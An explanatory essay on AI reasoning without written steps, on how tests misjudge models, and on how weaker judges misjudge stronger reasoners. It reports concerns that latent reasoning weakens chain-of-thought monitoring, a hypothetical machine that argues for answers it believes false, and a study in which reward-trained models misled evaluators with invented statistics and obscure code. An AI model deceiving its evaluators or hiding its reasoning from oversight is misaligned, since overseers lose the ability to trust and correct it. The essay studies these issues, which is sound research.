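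The steps don't have to be in words. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), considers transformers that repeat a block of their middle layers, with more repetitions for longer inputs. Such a model can combine neighbouring swaps in pairs, so that 1,000 swaps become 500 rearrangements, then 250, and one after ten rounds. The number of repetitions only needs to grow with the logarithm of the input's length.

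### Feeding numbers back in

Words also carry little information. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, represents each token internally with 5,120 numbers, and most of the detail in those numbers is lost when the model picks one token. When the model processes later tokens, it can still use some of its earlier internal results, but not the last layer's output.

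Hao and colleagues (2024) removed this restriction in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. Their method, Coconut, feeds the list of numbers from the model's last layer, called a continuous thought, back in as the next input. Training starts with written solutions and replaces the written steps with continuous thoughts a few at a time. With GPT-2, a small model from 2019, Coconut did better than written steps on a search task (97 against 77.5 percent) but worse on school arithmetic problems (34 against 43 percent).

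In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping and colleagues (2025) built a model that repeats some of its layers before producing each token. It has two opening layers, a core of four and two closing layers. Running the core 32 times gives 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation from eight distinct layers. The model still writes ordinary text, but it can do more computation before each word.

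### Following every road at once

A search problem shows how continuous thoughts might help with reasoning. Suppose one-way roads lead from Start to A and B, from A to C and D, from B to E and F, and from F to Goal. C, D and E are dead ends. The task is to decide whether a traveller can get from Start to Goal.

A written chain usually follows one route at a time. If it tries the towns in alphabetical order, it writes A, C, D, B, E, F, Goal, which is seven names. A lucky chain writes B, F, Goal. A continuous thought could instead hold all the towns reached so far:

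| Step | Towns in the continuous thought |
|---|---|
| 0 | Start |
| 1 | Start, A, B |
| 2 | Start, A, B, C, D, E, F |
| 3 | Start, A, B, C, D, E, F, Goal |

This works because a model represents each town as a list of numbers and can add the lists together. Researchers call the sum a superposition. At each step, the model finds every road that begins at a town in the sum and adds the town at the other end. If every town had two roads to new towns, ten steps would reach 2,046 towns, and a written chain might have to name nearly all of them.

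Zhu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Reasoning by Superposition* that a two-layer transformer can solve this kind of problem in D continuous steps, where D is the diameter of the network, the largest number of roads on the shortest route between any two connected towns. With written steps, the best known method for a transformer of fixed depth takes on the order of n² steps, where n is the number of towns. For 100 towns and a diameter of 10, that means 10 continuous steps against something on the order of 10,000 written ones. Nobody has proved that written steps need so many.

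### Do trained models search this way?

The theorem shows that suitable weights exist. In *The Illusion of Superposition?*, Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) tested whether models learn to use them. They used a puzzle that resembles the road map, with statements such as "every dax is a wug" and "every wug is a blicket", and a question about whether Rex the dax is a blicket or a gorple.

They first took models already trained on ordinary text and trained them further with Coconut. GPT-2 answered 99 percent of the puzzles correctly, both with its continuous thoughts and after the researchers removed them. Across four models, removing the thoughts lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point. The researchers also translated the internal numbers into the nearest words and found that the final answer dominated from the start. The models had apparently learned a shortcut that produced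 the answer in one pass, then copied that answer from thought to thought.

Small models that learned the task from scratch behaved differently. A two-layer model scored 94.5 percent with its continuous thoughts and 13.8 percent without them. The drop shows that the model needed the thoughts, but it may have used them to follow only one route. Better evidence of parallel search is that the thoughts gave most weight to the correct next item while keeping substantial weight on the alternatives. Width mattered more than depth. Among models of about the same total size, a wide one with two layers scored 96 percent and a narrow one with 12 layers scored 72 percent, which makes sense if a model needs room to hold many possibilities at once.

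Ordinary training on text may discourage mixtures, since it rewards a model for settling on the next word. Backour (2026), in *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models*, tested this with words that have obvious colours. He blended the numbers that represent "blood", "grass" and "sky" in the proportions one half, one quarter and one quarter, then put the blend in place of a word in a question asking what colour it was. A model that preserved the blend would give "red" a probability of 50 percent. Across six such sets of words and ten wordings of the question, the model gave the colour of the largest part a probability of 99.5 percent.

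Backour compared eight trained models with untrained copies of the same design, scoring how well each preserved a blend. A score of 1 means that the blend survives exactly, and 0 means that its larger part takes over completely. The largest Qwen model scored 0.13, while its untrained copies averaged 0.61. For the smallest Qwen model, the scores were 0.63 and 0.82. Training lowered the score in every model, usually by more in larger ones.

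Even a network that preserved blends perfectly could lose them when it feeds its output back in. Suppose a blend gives a share *w* to option A and the rest to option B, and let *u* = 2*w* − 1, so that *u* is 0 for an even blend and 1 for pure A. In the simplest case, Backour shows that each step changes *u* as follows:

new *u* = tanh(*L* × *u* ÷ 2)

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, and *L* measures how much the ranking of what should come next differs between the two options. If *L* is 4, a share of 55 percent for A grows to 60, 69, 82, 93 and then 97 percent in five steps. If *L* is 1, the blend drifts towards an even split. After five steps, starting shares of 75 and 25 percent become about 51 and 49 percent, leaving little information about which option was ahead. Only values near 2 prevent both the growing imbalance and the drift towards an even split for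 long, and Backour measured values mostly above 2 in two trained models.

These experiments concern blends of words, and other training methods may avoid the collapse. In *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, Deng, Pang and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce blends that summarise stretches of a written solution. They report that these models did better on six sets of mathematics problems than models trained on the written solutions, with chains 2.7 to 5.5 times shorter. Their analysis suggests that the blends contain several lines of reasoning.

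In *MUX*, Suleymanzade, Gozeten and colleagues (2026) also pack several written tokens into one continuous thought, but they give each position a different weight. With equal weights, "5 − 3" and "3 − 5" would produce the same blend. With weights of 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7, the 5 gets 4/7 in the first expression and 1/7 in the second, so the order can be recovered. They prove that one such thought can carry out a whole step of the road search, and their models beat both written and continuous methods on two search tasks. This kind of latent reasoning can be legible, because its training ties each thought to particular words.

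Many words in a chain of thought seem easy to compress, but some steps seem to need their own full pass through the model. In *SuperThoughts*, Xiong, Garg and colleagues (2026) made a small mathematics model process two tokens at a time, and its score on a set of 500 problems fell from 72.4 to 55.6 percent. When the model could return to single tokens whenever it was unsure of the second one, it scored 73 percent with chains about a third shorter.

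### GPT-6 Astra

Most of these experiments used small models. In September 2026, a similar technique became controversial in one of the most capable models available. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique improved OpenAI's forthcoming GPT-6 Astra but would also make less of its thinking visible. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, describes the technique as repeating layers in part of the model, which saves computing power.

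The report alarmed people who rely on chains of thought to oversee models. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Several experts told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further.

OpenAI disputed the report. Its researchers said they had limited the use of repeated layers to keep the model's reasoning legible. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as writing that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". If so, Astra can do at most about twice as many dependent operations per token as a model from 2023. Pachocki expected chains of thought to become harder to monitor, but for reasons unrelated to such design changes.

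Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models. According to Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, OpenAI acknowledged this and said it was not intentional. Repeated layers may not be the cause. Raschka, in *openai astra looped transformers*, points out that they do not suppress a chain of thought by themselves. They let a model do more computation before each token, so it may need fewer written steps, but making a model larger has the same effect.

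According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that Astra, without written steps, solved problems that would take strong mathematics students about 40 minutes, whereas the problems earlier models solved this way would take those students about 6 minutes.

A separate test produced a similar but very uncertain figure. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that people need roughly 15 to 40 minutes for the tasks that Astra gets right half the time when it must answer immediately, within a wider range of 8 minutes to an hour. Astra did too well on the 37 sets of tasks for them to show the limit of its ability. A curve fitted to the 31 sets with short answers gave 2.5 hours. Adding ten imaginary sets of much longer tasks, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, reduced this to about 19 minutes.

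Without written steps, Astra solved 77 percent of competition mathematics problems, compared with 39 percent for the earlier GPT-5.5. The improvement over GPT-5.5 was smaller on sudoku, from 25 to 31 percent, and on KenKen, a similar puzzle with arithmetic, from 3 to 15 percent. Both puzzles often require a long series of deductions that depend on one another, and theory predicts that a model without written steps will struggle with these.

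Astra's score also rose by about 12 percentage points when the testers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each competition problem. The numbers contained nothing about the solution, and because the testers supplied them, Astra could not use them to feed a result from its last layer back to its first. They probably gave the network more positions at which to compute in parallel. Some of the benefit of a chain of thought may likewise come from extra computation rather than the meaning of its words.

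Depth alone does not explain Astra's improvement. *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* reports a test in which Astra, without written steps, could do tasks that take humans about four times as long as those GPT-5.6 Sol could do, and seven times as long as those GPT-4 could do. Astra's computation is at most twice as deep as GPT-4's, so the gap is hard to explain by depth unless Astra uses its layers much better. Human time is also an imperfect measure of serial work. A student may spend most of 40 minutes recalling methods and doing slow arithmetic, which a model can do in a few layers.

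Reasoning therefore does not need words, in people or in machines. But nobody has shown that machines can do without them on the hardest tasks. Astra still writes out steps for some problems, and the latent methods that match written reasoning have mostly done so in small models that learned from written solutions. Long problems seem to require long series of dependent steps, and nobody yet knows whether developers can train models to carry out the longest series reliably without writing anything down.

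## How tests built for people misjudge other reasoners

Psychologists and teachers wrote most tests of reasoning for people, so they could take some abilities for granted. Someone who sits a written test can see individual letters, count a short list and work out what answer is expected. A machine that lacks one of these abilities may fail a test even if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. It may also pass by a method that no person uses, and the evaluator must then decide whether the method is any good.

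### Competence and performance

Cohen used Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance to defend human reasoners, and the same distinction applies to machines. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf define the terms without assuming human-like knowledge. Performance is how well a system's behaviour meets a standard of success on a task. Competence is the system's computational capacity to meet it under fair testing conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or know the material but perform badly because of panic.

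Millière and Rathkopf think researchers apply this distinction to language models in only one direction. When a model does well, critics ask whether it memorised the answers, but when it does badly, they conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this inference auxiliary oversight, because it overlooks side conditions that can make a capable system fail. The other error they identify is mechanistic chauvinism, which is insisting that a system use human methods.

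*Deflating Deflationism* gives a simple example of a side condition. Language models have often miscounted the r's in "strawberry". A model receives the word as tokens, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", rather than as ten letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor counting.

A defender could excuse any failure this way, so the excuse needs a test. Millière and Rathkopf require that the side condition lower performance and be conceptually separate from the ability being tested. An evaluator can check the first requirement by removing the condition and seeing whether the model succeeds, but the change must not supply that ability. For example, if a student fails an arithmetic test and then passes with a calculator, the pass doesn't show that nerves caused the failure.

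### Grammar, asked and unasked

Children sometimes fail a test because they misunderstand the question. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, looked for a similar effect in 13 open models. Researchers can test a model's grammar by asking it which of two sentences is better, such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs", or by comparing the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Comparing probabilities generally produced higher scores, and the difference tended to shrink as models grew. Asking the model to choose therefore makes small models look worse at grammar than they are.

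An easier format can also make a model look more capable than it is. Hu and Frank used variants of the bat-and-ball problem, including one in which a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. In one version of the test, a model succeeded if it gave the correct answer ($1.50 for the coat) a higher probability than the intuitive one ($3). Large models strongly preferred the intuitive answers. Small models slightly preferred the correct ones, but they preferred strange answers to both. A small model could therefore score higher than a large one without being able to solve the problem.

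Another dispute concerns sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", in which "holds" must agree with "man" and "are" with "keys". In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021), Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues compared the probabilities that four versions of GPT-2 gave to the right and wrong verbs. The models made few mistakes on the inner verb without "near the cabinet". With such a phrase, they did worse than chance in one condition, where a singular noun stood between two plurals ("The keys that the man near the cabinets..."). In an earlier experiment, people also found such sentences hard but did better than chance.

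But Andrew Lampinen pointed out, according to Millière and Rathkopf, that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had none. When he put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than the ones people had faced. The examples may have taught the models the pattern, but people may have learned from their training too, so Lampinen's comparison is still the fairer one.

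Model size may matter as well as the examples. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes a large model that outperforms people on almost all the nested structures, and suggests that language models may be better at retaining content over time. Linguists have long attributed people's trouble with deeply nested sentences to limited memory rather than poor knowledge of grammar, but critics of GPT-2 did not make the same allowance for its errors.

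### A scrambled alphabet

If "abc" changes to "abd", what should "pqrs" change to? Most people say "pqrt", replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including this one. Critics suspected that the model had learned from similar puzzles online, so they invented new alphabets. Hodel and West's *Response* (2023) used one that begins:

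x y l k w b f z t n j r

In this alphabet, if "x y l k" changes to "x y l w", then "b f z t" should change to "b f z n". In a harder version, the last letter moves two places, so "x y l k" becomes "x y l b" and "b f z t" becomes "b f z j".

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell gave people and GPT models analogy problems that used scrambled alphabets or alphabets of symbols. People did about as well as they did with the ordinary alphabet, but the models did much worse. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' ability to make analogies was less general than people's.

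Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that the new puzzles require counting places in a list, which models did badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code to find each letter's position, it did about as well as people. It had done significantly worse without code. GPT-4 still had to work out what to do with the positions, so the code did not supply the analogy.

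GPT-4's higher score with code is good evidence that it could solve the puzzles, but weaker evidence that counting had been the obstacle. In the test without code, Webb and colleagues told GPT-4 to give only the answer. In the test with code, GPT-4 usually wrote out its reasoning as well, and that alone might have raised its score. Lewis and Mitchell had also found that the models could generally name the next letter in each new alphabet. But naming one letter is easier than tracking several while working out a rule, so counting may still have been part of the difficulty.

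The best models now do far better than people on this test. In *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, Long, Xu and Parhi (2026) gave five models 1,200 puzzles each in Hodel and West's alphabet. GPT-5.4 solved 99 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 97 percent of the harder ones, on which people averaged 51.5 percent in Webb and colleagues' study. GLM-5.3 solved 59 percent of the ordinary puzzles and 29.5 percent of the harder ones. The alphabet had been public for three years, so some models may have been trained on it. But GPT-5.4 solved only 89 percent of the ordinary puzzles at its lowest reasoning-effort setting, which suggests that it was working out at least some of the answers.

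### More steps for the same question

Sometimes a test result depends on how much computation the model uses. Millière and Rathkopf tested a model that Geiping and colleagues built to repeat some of its layers. They asked it to fill the gap in a sentence about making lamps by putting glow sticks in jars: "had to get larger jars because the ___ were too big". With few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and with more it favoured "glow sticks", the correct answer. They compare this to a student who fails to solve a problem mentally but succeeds with pen and paper.

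Geiping and colleagues also found that more repetitions raised the model's scores on whole sets of reasoning problems. This is stronger evidence than one sentence with two possible answers, where a model could switch to the right one by luck. A low score may therefore reflect how much computation the evaluator allowed. The score still matters to anyone who has to use the model with that allowance, just as an employer may care how well someone works under time pressure.

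### Adding with angles

Mechanistic chauvinism is easiest to assess when researchers know exactly how a machine gets its answers. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains how a small transformer did addition modulo 113. Modular addition works like a 12-hour clock, on which five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. The network's clock had 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gave 7.

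A person would add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network treated each number as an angle. On an ordinary clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so nine o'clock is at 270 degrees and five more hours add 150. The total is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or two o'clock.

The network represented each angle by its cosine and sine, and combined two angles, *x* and *y*, using formulas from school trigonometry:

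cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

For 270 and 150 degrees, the cosines are 0 and −0.87 and the sines are −1 and 0.5. The total therefore has a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of 0.87, which are the values for 60 degrees. The network then compared the total with the angle *z* of every possible answer:

score = cos(*x* + *y* − *z*)

| Possible answer | Distance from 60 degrees | Score |
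|---|---|---|
| Two o'clock | 0 degrees | 1 |
| One or three o'clock | 30 degrees | 0.87 |
| Eight o'clock | 180 degrees | −1 |

On a single clock with 113 hours, the neighbours of the right answer are about 3 degrees away and would score 0.998, against 1 for the right answer. The network separated them more clearly by using five clocks. Moving forward one hour meant turning 14 of these 3-degree steps on the first clock, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 on the others. If all five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and each of its neighbours scores about −2.

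Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network worked this way. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right, so it could not have relied on a memorised table. They also altered its internal results to remove any one of the five clocks, which made its answers considerably worse. Removing everything except the five clocks made its answers slightly better.

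A test halfway through training would have misjudged this network. It first memorised the training examples. It then gradually developed the angle method, but kept failing on new pairs because the memorised answers interfered. Its scores on new pairs rose suddenly only when further training removed those answers. Millière and Rathkopf call this mechanistic interference, and count it as another way a system's performance can hide its competence.

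The network can do clock arithmetic, even though it uses cosines and people don't. But its method generalizes only within a narrow domain. A person who understands clock arithmetic can switch to a clock with 97 hours, while this network would need more training to do so.

Linguists have a similar dispute about grammar. According to Millière and Rathkopf, many in Chomsky's tradition deny that language models have real competence in syntax, because the models are statistical systems that learn to predict words. Yet studies of models' internals increasingly suggest that the models represent the nested structure of sentences. If a linguist defines competence as having the particular system that people supposedly have, no experiment on a model can count as evidence that the model is competent.

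Linguists have a better reason than most to care about the human process, since they want to explain human language. Even so, Millière (2024) argues in *Language Models as Models of Language* that carefully controlled experiments on models could help test theories of how people acquire language.

### Two routes to 95

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found another unfamiliar method when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One route through the network estimated the sum, while a parallel route worked out that the last digit was 5. If the estimate puts the sum between 88 and 97, the only possible answer is 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9, writing 5 and carrying 1.

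The model's description of its method was not very faithful, but that does not make the method bad. People also estimate sums and check last digits. Whether the method is general depends on how well it works on other sums. If the estimate is too rough, combining it with the last digit should give answers that are off by exactly 10, such as 85 or 105 instead of 95. An evaluator could look for such errors, especially with larger numbers.

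### The horse that did arithmetic

New problems can distinguish a general method from a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on them. Mitchell illustrates this with Clever Hans in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a 2025 lecture. Hans was a German horse who became famous in 1904 for answering questions, including sums, by tapping a hoof, even when his trainer was absent. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when he could not see the questioner's face or when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been using tiny changes in the questioner's expression to know when to stop tapping.

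Pfungst suspected that Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, was reading cues from his questioners, so he tested Hans with questioners who didn't know the answers, and Hans usually failed. Even a thousand new sums would not have revealed this if the questioners had known the answers. Similarly, a model that adds correctly might have memorized the sums, and one way to check might be to test it on sums that are unlikely to appear in its training text.

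Looking inside a network can help when its behaviour does not settle the question, but researchers can find patterns there that play no part in its answers. Millière and Rathkopf warn that people may then project human methods onto the network. Nanda and colleagues guarded against this by removing parts of the computation and measuring the effect.

Mitchell's group asked people and models to explain their answers to visual puzzles in which a rule changes one coloured grid into another. When they produced the right grid, people gave the intended rule about 90 percent of the time and models about 70 percent. In the other cases, the models' rules were wrong, or they fitted the examples but missed the concept the puzzle was meant to test. Mitchell concludes that scores alone can overstate how well models reason about abstract concepts.

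Some of these unintended rules may deserve more credit. The models received the colours as numbers, and at least one rule relied on properties of those numbers. A few examples usually fit many rules, so a test that accepts only the intended rule partly measures whether the solver shares human concepts. Mitchell has a practical reason to care about shared concepts, because a model with different ones may apply what it has learned in ways people do not expect.

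Mitchell wants AI researchers to test one another's explanations as psychologists do. For example, in 2007, researchers reported that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet climb a hill over one that pushed it down. In 2012, another group noticed that the climber had bounced at the top only when it got help, and found that babies preferred the puppet associated with the bouncing. The first team published a defence in 2015, but a replication by 37 laboratories in 2024 found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell also advises researchers to repeat questions, vary their wording, study a system's mistakes, and publish disappointing results. These practices would expose both undeserved successes and undeserved failures.

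### Flattering people and flattering machines

Evaluators can be unfair to machines by overestimating people. Millière and Rathkopf mention the philosopher Cameron Buckner's term "anthropofabulation" for defining mental abilities by the human case while exaggerating how well humans do. Evaluators could easily make this mistake with the harder scrambled-alphabet puzzles, which look solvable by any careful adult. People got only about half of them right, so an evaluator who demanded near-perfect answers as proof of reasoning would have to deny that most of those people can reason.

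The opposite danger is anthropomorphic bias, crediting a system with human qualities without sufficient evidence. Mitchell compares photographs of a baby, a monkey and a robot that all appear to be smiling, though the monkey is terrified and the robot is following a program. People can make the same mistake when they interpret exam results. A person who passes a medical licensing exam can probably do many things the exam does not test, but a model may pass by other means. Mitchell cites what the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls "approximate retrieval", in which a model pieces together an answer from similar questions and answers in its training data.

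Kambhampati and colleagues have also warned against treating the text a model writes before its answer as a record of its thinking. Phrases such as "wait, let me check" sound like a person noticing a mistake, but a model may produce them because they are common in the text it learned from. The example of adding 36 and 59 supports this caution, since the model described a familiar method that it had not used.

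Which bias is more dangerous depends on the decision. A hospital choosing a diagnostic program should worry most about tests that overstate the program's ability, because patients will suffer if it fails on unfamiliar cases. Someone checking whether a model could help make a weapon should worry most about tests that understate the model's ability, because a better prompt or more computation might reveal it later.

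### When machines should resemble people

Millière and Rathkopf accept that research on machine abilities has to start from human abilities, since those are the clearest examples available. They object only to treating human features as requirements. For some purposes, though, likeness to people matters most.

*On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes human-level systems, which score as well as people, from human-like ones, which also share people's errors, doubts and disagreements. Ying and colleagues want machines to behave like people but do not require them to follow the same internal steps. Their main practical reasons are that people can work more easily with a machine whose actions they can predict, and that researchers can use human-like systems to simulate people, for example when planning a study. They exclude tasks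 such as proving theorems, where copying human errors could do harm.

They also show that many tests of human-like judgement measure it poorly. They took 30 questions from each of nine such tests, on subjects such as morality, irony and social situations, and asked 117 people to answer some of them. On average, people agreed with the official answers 69.7 percent of the time, but on a test of whether remarks are supportive, they agreed only 45 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The official answer for one remark, "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", was "unsupportive", but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness.

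A model that scored 100 percent on that test would be unlike most people. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend comparing a model with the whole range of human answers. An average can hide a division. For example, some people see the dress in a famous photograph as blue and black, while others see it as white and gold. Nearly everyone is sure of the colours, so an unsure model would match the average but resemble almost nobody.

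Ying and colleagues admit that it is unclear which human errors a machine should share. This seems to depend on whether the machine has to predict people or be predictable to them. A program that teaches algebra should predict that many students will say the ball costs 10 cents, but it should not make that mistake itself. A robot that carries a table with someone has a stronger reason to behave as a person would, because its partner has to guess its next move. Even then, only its movements need to match what its partner expects, and it can compute them in any way.

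## How a weaker reasoner misjudges a stronger one

Most of the tests described so far had a defensible answer key, such as the rules of arithmetic. For many important questions nobody has such a key, so evaluators mark a machine against their own opinions. When the machine reasons better than they do, they mark its correct answers wrong wherever their own opinions are mistaken.

### Marking with a faulty key

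A judge answers 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 900 right. A machine answers the same questions and gets 990 right. Suppose their errors are independent, meaning that the machine is equally likely to go wrong whether or not the judge did:

| | Machine right | Machine wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge right | 891 | 9 |
| Judge wrong | 99 | 1 |

The judge doesn't know which answers are right, so the judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The judge and the machine agree on 892 of the 1,000 questions, the 891 both got right and the one both got wrong, so the machine scores 89.2 percent. A program that copied the judge would score 100 percent but be right only 90 percent of the time. The judge would therefore prefer the copy to the more accurate machine, and training that rewarded agreement would push the machine towards copying the judge.

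The judge and the machine disagree on 108 questions, and the machine is right on 99 of them. A judge who assumes the machine is wrong whenever they disagree is therefore mistaken in about 92 percent of those cases.

The key still has some use. If errors are independent, a machine with accuracy *m* scores 0.9*m* + 0.1(1 − *m*), or 0.1 + 0.8*m*, so better machines get higher scores. Judges who knew their own accuracy could calculate the machine's accuracy from its score. A score of 0.892, for example, gives (0.892 − 0.1) ÷ 0.8 = 0.99. A perfect machine would score 90 percent, so a machine that scores higher must share some of the judge's errors.

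### Shared errors

Working backwards fails if the errors might not be independent. Suppose the judge knows only that the score was 89.2 percent and that 100 of the judge's own answers are wrong. Let *w* be the number of questions both got wrong. Both are then right on 892 − *w* questions, and the machine alone is right on 100 − *w*:

machine's right answers = 992 − 2*w*

If *w* is 1, the machine gets 990 answers right, as before. If *w* is 100, the machine repeats all of the judge's errors, adds 108 of its own and gets only 792 right. The judge sees 108 disagreements in both cases, but should almost always defer to the machine in the first and never in the second.

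Shared errors also make agreement weaker evidence that an answer is right. If the 99 percent machine made all ten of its mistakes on questions the judge also got wrong, the two would agree on 910 answers, and ten of those would be wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 892 answers, and only one would be wrong.

Using more models to judge an answer helps only if they make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested panels of three models that judged whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55 percent of the time, and the best panel was right 89.61 percent of the time. Three equally good judges with independent errors would have reached about 97 percent by majority vote, but the top judges shared most of their mistakes.

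*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined cases in which Jev, the decision model that failed the edited conjunction task, confidently gave an answer that the official labels marked wrong. In 82 of 83 such cases, the median verdict of three strong language models matched Jev's. The models may share a blind spot, but some of the labels could also be mistaken, and we can't tell which from the models' agreement alone.

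### A machine that argues for its answers

A machine might also have learned to win the judge's approval, either by shifting its answer towards what the judge already believes (sycophancy) or by persuading the judge to accept its answer.

Suppose the machine calculates the right answer to 99 percent of the questions but, on a random tenth of all questions, argues for the answer it calculates to be false. It disagrees with the judge's first opinion on about 186 questions and is right on about 89 of those, or 48 percent. A judge who always deferred to this machine would be right 89.2 percent of the time, slightly less often than without it, while one who always deferred to the honest machine would be right 99 percent of the time. From the answers alone, the judge could not distinguish this machine from an honest one that is right 89.2 percent of the time.

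*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how easily an adviser can talk people out of a correct answer. People judged claims about COVID-19 and then questioned a model, GPT-4o, that was instructed to argue for one side. When people had been wrong and the adviser argued for the truth, 74.7 percent changed their answer. When they had been right and the adviser argued for the falsehood, 50.7 percent changed it. True arguments were more persuasive, but people had been right more often than wrong, so there were more correct answers to lose. People switched to an opposing adviser's answer roughly 133 times, and only about 62 of those switches led to the right answer.

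### How well people judge machine answers

A judge who is right 90 percent of the time is realistic for some expert work. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes a collection of more than 5,000 proofs written by language models, on which human graders were 90.4 percent accurate. The best model was 85.4 percent accurate when grading, and models were significantly worse at finding errors in their own proofs. People do much worse when they have little time or when the model has learned to please them.

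Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied two small models before and after training by reward. One answered questions about long stories and argued for its answer, and 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. The other wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. Training made people approve more answers but barely improved the answers:

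| Task and source of reward | Rise in approval | Evaluations that were wrong | Wrong outputs that people approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, imitating judgements of such arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, imitating chatbot users' preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

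An error rate of 58.5 percent is worse than tossing a coin when there are two answers to choose from. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. Its programs became harder to read, so the students relied on their own tests, and some faulty programs passed all of them. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they had not become lazy.

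This experiment was influential, but its training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll point out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the program giving the reward never saw the stories. The model saw them cut so short that about 87 percent of the questions were unanswerable. When they repeated the version based on chatbot users' preferences with a newer model and complete stories, training raised accuracy from 49 to 72 percent. They did not repeat the tests on people.

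The experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary reward training teaches models to mislead. It is better evidence about what happens when whoever gives the reward can't check the answer and so can only reward sounding right. The evaluators did have the stories, but the arguments still fooled many of them in three minutes.

People's opinions about machines can also affect how they judge a machine's arguments. Cun, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, asked Chinese students to rate the logic of two passages on the same topic, one by a student and one by a chatbot. The passages were unlabeled, but in the first of two rounds about nine in ten students correctly guessed which was the chatbot's. Raters who preferred the student's passage tended to overlook the clear structure of the chatbot's, while those who preferred the chatbot's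 passage didn't notice that the chatbot had made up its evidence.

Cun and colleagues conclude that students' views of AI's logic shaped their ratings. But the students gave those views in the same questionnaire as the ratings, so reading the passages may have shaped the views. Students who preferred the chatbot's passage also had a lower average score for their opinion of AI's logic (3.46 against 3.76), which contradicts the conclusion unless a high score means a low opinion. The study used only one pair of passages, so it is at best a reason to hide the author's identity when asking people to judge an argument.

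Noticing a mistake may not be enough either. In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. The researchers had planted errors in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44 percent of the planted errors and wrongly objected to 10 percent of the correct assessments. They revised their own ratings about as rarely after a planted error (21 percent) as after a correct assessment (17 percent).

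### Move 37 and the four grandmasters

In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. In the second game, AlphaGo's move 37 surprised Lee and the commentators. Experts at first took it for a mistake, so anyone grading AlphaGo's moves by expert opinion at the time would have marked it wrong. AlphaGo won the game, and players came to regard the move as a very good one.

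Admiring every strange move would be equally unwise. AlphaGo won the match 4–1, and it must have played some bad moves in the game it lost. Experts can tell whether a strange move is brilliant or a blunder only by working out what follows from it or seeing how the game turns out.

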